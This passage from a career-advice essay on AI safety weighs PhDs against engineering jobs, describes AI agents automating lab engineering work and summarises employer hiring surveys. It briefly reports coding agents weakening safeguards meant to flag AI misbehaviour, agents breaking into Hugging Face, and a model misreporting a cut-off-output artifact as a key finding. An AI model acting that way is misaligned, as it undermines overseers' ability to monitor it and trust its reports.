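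Krueger thought the choice depended largely on timelines. He considered academia clearly the better choice if AGI was at least 5 to 10 years away, and agreed with a reader that for someone only starting a PhD, the threshold was more like 10 to 15 years. For a student starting in autumn 2027, that is between 2037 and 2042. Ord's median forecast of 2038 only just falls in that range, and Kokotajlo expects transformative AI much sooner.

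Krueger has moved further towards advocacy. He helped to set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, later joined the University of Montreal, and in *AI is not inevitable* announced Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from his university in 2026, which is the freedom he wanted from an academic job, but it means he is not taking new students.

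### Which academic work has changed what labs do

Since 2023, the clearest examples of companies adopting academic safety research have involved ideas that took little computing power to test. Researchers at Stanford developed DPO, a simpler alternative to RLHF, and tested it on models with up to about 6 billion parameters. Meta then used it to train its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. But DPO makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so it is only partly a success for safety.

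Zou and colleagues' attack showed companies that someone with a small open model could find weaknesses in their products, and other researchers adopted it as a standard test. Zico Kolter, a co-author, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety committee. He was probably appointed more for his whole career than for this one paper, but the appointment gave an academic a formal say in a lab's decisions.

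Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students and funders had drawn some academics who study language into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a neural network follows. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the field's popularity on Anthropic's leaders and associated donors. According to the publication Transformer, Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work in the area. If students pick a topic because labs are interested in it, the labs may have lost interest by the time the students graduate.

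A few cases suggest that academic work is more likely to reach the labs when the idea works on a small model and a company can then test it on a large one. These cases cannot show how often academic work reaches the labs, especially since companies rarely explain where a method came from.

### What to ask a supervisor

An applicant should describe to the prospective supervisor an experiment they would like to run in their second year, and ask how the group would pay for it. A project on jailbreaks might need four GPUs and a few hundred dollars for hosted models, which many groups could afford. A project on filtering training data might need $60,000 of computing, and the supervisor should be able to name the grant or cluster that would provide it.

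"We have a cluster" is not enough of an answer. Of the 87 academic clusters that *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identifies, ten were open only to particular research groups, while nine required no more than a simple request. More useful questions are:

- How many GPUs can one student use at once, of what type, and for how long?
- How long is the queue in the weeks before a conference deadline?
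- Can a job run across several machines?
- Is there money for cloud computing and hosted models, and who approves it?
- When do the current grants and allocations end?
- Who keeps the group's training software working?
- Can students spend time at a company, and would they be free to publish what they did there?

Applicants can check a supervisor's answers with current students. The most useful question is which experiment the students gave up on, and whether the reason was money, the queue for computing time, or having no one who could get the code to run. Applicants should also ask the supervisor about plans to take leave or join a company, since a student's access to computing often depends on the supervisor's grants and contacts.

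## 2025 to 2026: AI writes much of the code, and the advice changes

By autumn 2026, AI agents, which are systems that work through tasks on a computer by themselves, often for hours, were writing machine-learning code, watching training runs and tracing the bugs that stopped them. These tasks had made up most of Ziegler's work at OpenAI in 2018. Labs still employed research engineers, who now spent more of their time deciding which tasks to give agents and checking the results. Advisers who had told programmers to skip the PhD now had to explain what a beginner could do that an agent couldn't.

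### How much of the work AI does

The highest figure comes from Anthropic. In October 2026, the news outlet Infobae reported that, according to the company's securities filing, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, The Next Web had published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

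AI's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the work. An agent can write a thousand lines in a few minutes, while Rahtz spent a couple of months on a fault that probably took only a few lines to fix. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on how its staff use agents, warns that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to connect to research progress.

Anthropic's other measure, which is more useful for career advice, is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The company estimates that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and that Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it. A two-day job therefore counts 16 times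 as much as a one-hour job. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the 26%, and it may rate its own work too generously.

OpenAI measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. For the September report, an AI classifier went through researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. It updated the method for a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

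By October, agents were completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers got better at guessing what an agent could handle, the rates would have risen even if the models had not improved.

The rates also varied by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers. Monitoring runs suits a new research engineer, while serving a large model efficiently takes the knowledge of distributed systems that Jones was looking for in 2021.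 This suggests that agents are replacing junior engineering work faster than specialist work, though the two kinds of task may also differ in length.

An agent that fails alone may still succeed with an engineer's help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Benchmarks and office work

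The evaluation group METR tests models on tasks that it has also given to skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the people METR tested.

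OpenAI's agents finish slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon on the company's own work is probably no more than a few hours, around a tenth of METR's figure. The models are not all the same, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or on how a particular cluster behaves.

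*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at an 80% success rate, which matters more to an engineer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Naam estimated METR horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on a general index of capability. The estimate for OpenAI's models was 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had observed in real use, and the estimate for Google's was 41 times as long as the horizon observed there. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that could handle a task lasting a full working day on the benchmark would manage about 15 minutes of real work. Some of the gap may be error, since Naam estimated the benchmark horizons instead of measuring them. He also discusses the objection that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which would make the real horizon look too short.

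For someone choosing a career, the company figures are the better guide to what agents do now, because they come from the job itself. METR's figures are better for following the trend, because the tasks don't change when researchers decide to delegate different work.

### Whether research goes faster

Labs could write 45 times as much code without doing research any faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines whether progress really accelerated, using internal evidence that Anthropic shared with METR. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

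This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at the company may have contributed. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

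Commentators drew very different conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and thought AI might be less than a year from improving itself without people. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) replied with data from OpenAI. Staff there were changing about eight times as much code per person as before, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models were not far behind Anthropic's, so if agents had doubled the speed of research at one company, the other should have shown a large gain too.

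The number of experiments is an imperfect test, because computing power limits how many a lab can run. OpenAI wrote in September that experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but warned that its supply of chips had also grown. Better code might also lead to better experiments rather than more of them. Still, Grendel1209's point is a serious one for engineers, because if computing power limits how many experiments a team can run, writing the code faster eventually stops helping.

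In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers only roughly indicate how much work the agents replace.

The work of answering researchers' technical questions has visibly shrunk. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Requests also fell in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. Research engineers had often learned a lab's software, and which problems its scientists were working on, by answering such questions.

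### Where agents still go wrong

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

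One of the mistakes occurred in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce. In 22% of runs, the model reached the limit before giving an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A safety team that made the same error while testing for dangerous knowledge might conclude that a model lacked the knowledge when its output had only been cut off.

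An experienced research engineer would suspect the setup first. Rahtz needed this skill when his agent would not learn, and Huang and colleagues used it when they checked whether reward whitening made summaries worse or just shorter. The skill is hard to classify as engineering or science, and people can know how to write the code without having it.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a team can't rely on a model to grade its own work.

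These tests cover a small set of tasks at one organisation, and Epoch AI mostly collects data and writes reports rather than training models to be safe. METR tested something closer to safety research when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article says models probably do better at coding because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

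In interviews for the November report, researchers at OpenAI made similar complaints about the agents' research judgement and used the phrase "AI slop". But they also described a change between two models released in the same year. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

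### A worked example

Ziegler guessed that 75% of a researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. If AI speeds up only that part, judgement becomes a larger share of the job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 75 for implementation (writing, running and debugging code) and 25 for judgement (choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding what the result means). If AI makes implementation five times faster, those 75 hours become 15, and the whole project takes 40 hours, which is 2.5 times faster. Judgement still takes 25 hours, which is now about 63% of the total.

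In general, if implementation is a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. Even if implementation took no time, the 25 hours of judgement would remain, so the project would be at most four times faster.

The example relies on some generous assumptions. The 75% is one engineer's impression from 2018. The example also assumes that judgement takes as long as before, even though the researcher now has more results to think about, and that checking the AI's code and waiting for training runs take no time. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

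| Change | Hours left | Speed-up | Judgement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation 5 times faster | 40 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Implementation 20 times faster | 29 | 3.5 | 87% |
| Implementation 5 times faster, plus 10 hours of checking | 50 | 2.0 | 70%, counting checking as judgement |
| As in the first row, but 25 of the 75 hours are waiting for runs, which AI can't shorten | 60 | 1.7 | 42% |
| Implementation 5 times faster, judgement 2 times faster | 27.5 | 3.6 | 45% |
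| Both 5 times faster | 20 | 5.0 | 25% |

Checking could easily take more than ten hours. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics in October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. Safety experiments can be harder to check than proofs, which mathematicians can verify line by line, because an experiment can measure the wrong thing even when its code is correct.

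The effect on hiring depends on how many projects a team has. Suppose one scientist provides the judgement and three engineers do the implementation. After the fivefold speed-up, the scientist's projects need only 0.6 of an engineer, so the team could let two engineers go. It could instead keep all three and take on five times as many projects, but it would then need the judgement of five scientists and enough computing power for the extra experiments. Faster implementation therefore reduces the demand for engineers only where good questions or computing power are already scarce. A team with a long list of experiments it has never had time to run may want more engineers than before.

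Safety teams seem to have had such a list, since the labs that yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had a backlog of experiments. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff who moved into safety and the aftermath of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. So the use of agents and the number of people working on safety grew together, at least at OpenAI during those months.

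### If AI improves at judgement too

The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone who plans to rely on research taste. If AI speeds up judgement as much as implementation, judgement's share falls back to 25%, and a scientist's work is as exposed as an engineer's. Projects would then finish five times sooner, and a team would probably run out of computing before ideas.

There is some evidence of this already. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's success rate against the humans was 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Much of daily research work consists of such choices. But they come after somebody has picked the question, and people may choose especially badly at difficult points, so the result is weak evidence of who would plan a better project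 from the start.

OpenAI says its systems have reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out a well-defined task under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would then be about six months in. Companies often miss such targets, but a PhD is a bet that judgement will remain scarce for at least a decade, while a year spent retraining as an engineer is a smaller bet that implementation skills will remain scarce.

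Even then, someone would still have to decide whether to trust the AI's results, and this need is more pressing in safety than elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A product team can let an agent edit most of its code and check whether the product works, but a safety team that lets an agent edit the code that monitors agents needs a person who can read and understand the change.

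### What employers reported

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to update its 2024 study. The interviewer, John Teichman, spoke with people at labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. He summarized his impressions without reporting how many people said what. His summary also mixes reports about current hiring with forecasts, which deserve less trust.

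In their current hiring, the organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, the MATS term for people who run experiments quickly on an established agenda. Senior researchers who could supervise others were in shortest supply, so organisations looked for people who needed little supervision from the first day. Some large organisations had room for more staff but could not get the posts approved.

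Because a bad hire takes up so much supervision, employers relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. These counted for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. Employers gave little weight to academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship helps mainly because a mentor can watch someone work for months, though some employers found even three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

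MATS Research found two separate kinds of technical safety job at frontier labs. Research roles involve trying out new methods, while production roles involve building those methods into the models that customers use. A production change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, facts or following instructions. Nobody can practise production work outside a lab. It takes senior software engineering skill, and labs fill most of these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. An outsider's way in may be to join the company in another engineering post and move across. That first post may consist of making models more capable, which brings back the problem of spillover.

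The interviewees also said that senior engineers gain most from AI tools, because they notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent how to correct it. Juniors often accept code that works for now but will need rewriting. A tool that saves a senior engineer a week can therefore set a team back a week when a beginner uses it. The finding is based on managers' impressions, and MATS Research did not time anyone, but it fits the token-limit mistake at Epoch AI, which only a person who knew what to look for would have caught.

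Other surveys from the period also found that employers value experience, but the surveys differ on how much is enough. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers most wanted people who could take responsibility for a piece of work and lead it without help. They expected an engineer to be able to turn vague requirements into a working system, make sound design decisions in large codebases and help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. They expected a research lead to be a recognised expert with a record of publications. Candidates did not need years of work on AI safety, or a long CV if they had a few impressive projects. Most of these organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the pay at large technology companies, so they also looked for people who cared about the risks.

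80,000 Hours was more encouraging. In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who ran organisations working on AI safety. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the profiles that employers had most trouble finding: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. The list includes neither research engineers nor research scientists. Employers may still have struggled to find them, because the newsletter covers only the patterns that stood out, and many of the organisations may not have employed engineers.

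Barnes concluded that applicants did not need ten years of experience. Several respondents thought someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant work, could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or fellowship, but they made an exception for technical research. For engineering experience, respondents recommended start-ups. They also urged applicants to publish their projects, including things they had built with AI, so employers could see what they could do.

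By January 2026, 80,000 Hours was drawing attention to jobs outside engineering and science. Its article *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which relies largely on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, reports a serious shortage of research managers. People who worry about AI risk usually want to do research rather than manage it. A good research manager does not have to be a great researcher, and might come from project management or executive coaching. The article also describes a need for founders, executives who have run teams of more than 30 people, and mid-career staff who can oversee work by both people and AI.

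These surveys are less independent than they look. MATS supplied most of the January article as well as its own study, and because it trains researchers, it sees the shortage of mentors first-hand. BlueDot and 80,000 Hours were both directing readers to their own courses or job listings. The MATS study's finding that juniors are hard to place is more credible, because a training programme has no obvious reason to advertise it.

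Information security was one engineering speciality still in demand. An analysis described in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that almost half of the AI lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, but few programmes taught them. The review's writer was unsure how long the demand would last, since AI models were becoming very good at security work too.

### What employers predicted

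The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer people in junior technical jobs within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). They thought research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems would become more important. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors, who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments.

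Gleave made a similar argument in 2024, but he wanted more research leads because the field lacked good agendas, whereas employers now expected to want them because AI would be able to carry the agendas out. MATS Research thought that training people to set agendas might already do more good than training others to work on existing ones, even though employers were still mostly hiring Iterators.

A reader asked whether anyone had checked how accurate the 2024 study's predictions had been, because people who prepared for jobs as Connectors would suffer if the jobs never appeared. Nobody had checked systematically. MATS Research replied that the three types still seemed sound, and that labs now wanted Iterators with extreme research taste, or people with the strengths of both an Iterator and a Connector. Labs admitted that AI would largely replace an Iterator's usual skills in a few years.

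Employers know whom they have recently rejected, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve. The interviews took place before Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26%, so the change may come sooner than the managers expected. If Naam is right that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in an office, the change may come later. Even a correct forecast about AI would not be enough to predict how many Connectors organisations will hire, because one new agenda can occupy a whole organisation.

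### Whether to train as a research engineer now

The case for research engineering remains strong for experienced software engineers. Agents make them more productive, employers want people who can work unsupervised, and the tasks where agents fail most often include infrastructure work, which these engineers already know. They may need a few months to learn how experiments with models go wrong. Most guides suggested a longer period when engineers also had to learn to write all the code.

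Beginners have a weaker case than in 2018 or 2021. Ziegler could offer to do implementation work that OpenAI's scientists were glad to hand over, and learn the rest from them on the job. AI agents now do much of that work, and the scientists have less time to teach. In his 2026 conversation with Qureshi, Todd warned that AI could automate AI research within a few years. That is a reason for beginners to look for real work within months and to be wary of any slow preparation, including a six-year PhD.

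The skills to practise have changed as well. Reproducing a paper used to show that someone could write and debug the code, but an agent can now write much of it. A learner would gain more by having an agent reproduce the paper and then testing whether the result is believable. This involves running the code with several seeds, comparing the result with a baseline, reading the outputs, and looking for a limit or default setting that could have produced the finding. Writing a few algorithms by hand is still worthwhile, because people who have never done it find it hard to tell when an agent's version is wrong.

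Employers told MATS Research that newcomers also needed practice in large, shared codebases, and suggested that fellowships let them contribute to one. Some proposed four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let an organisation see four or five times as many candidates, though each would produce less research.

None of this replaces a first job, where senior engineers learned to spot bad code by writing some and having colleagues correct it. If safety organisations stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer seniors to hire later. A small organisation cannot do much about that alone, since a junior it trains may leave for a lab. Until somebody pays for the training, many beginners will have to get it at a start-up or an ordinary software company outside AI safety, then apply to safety organisations once they can work without much help.
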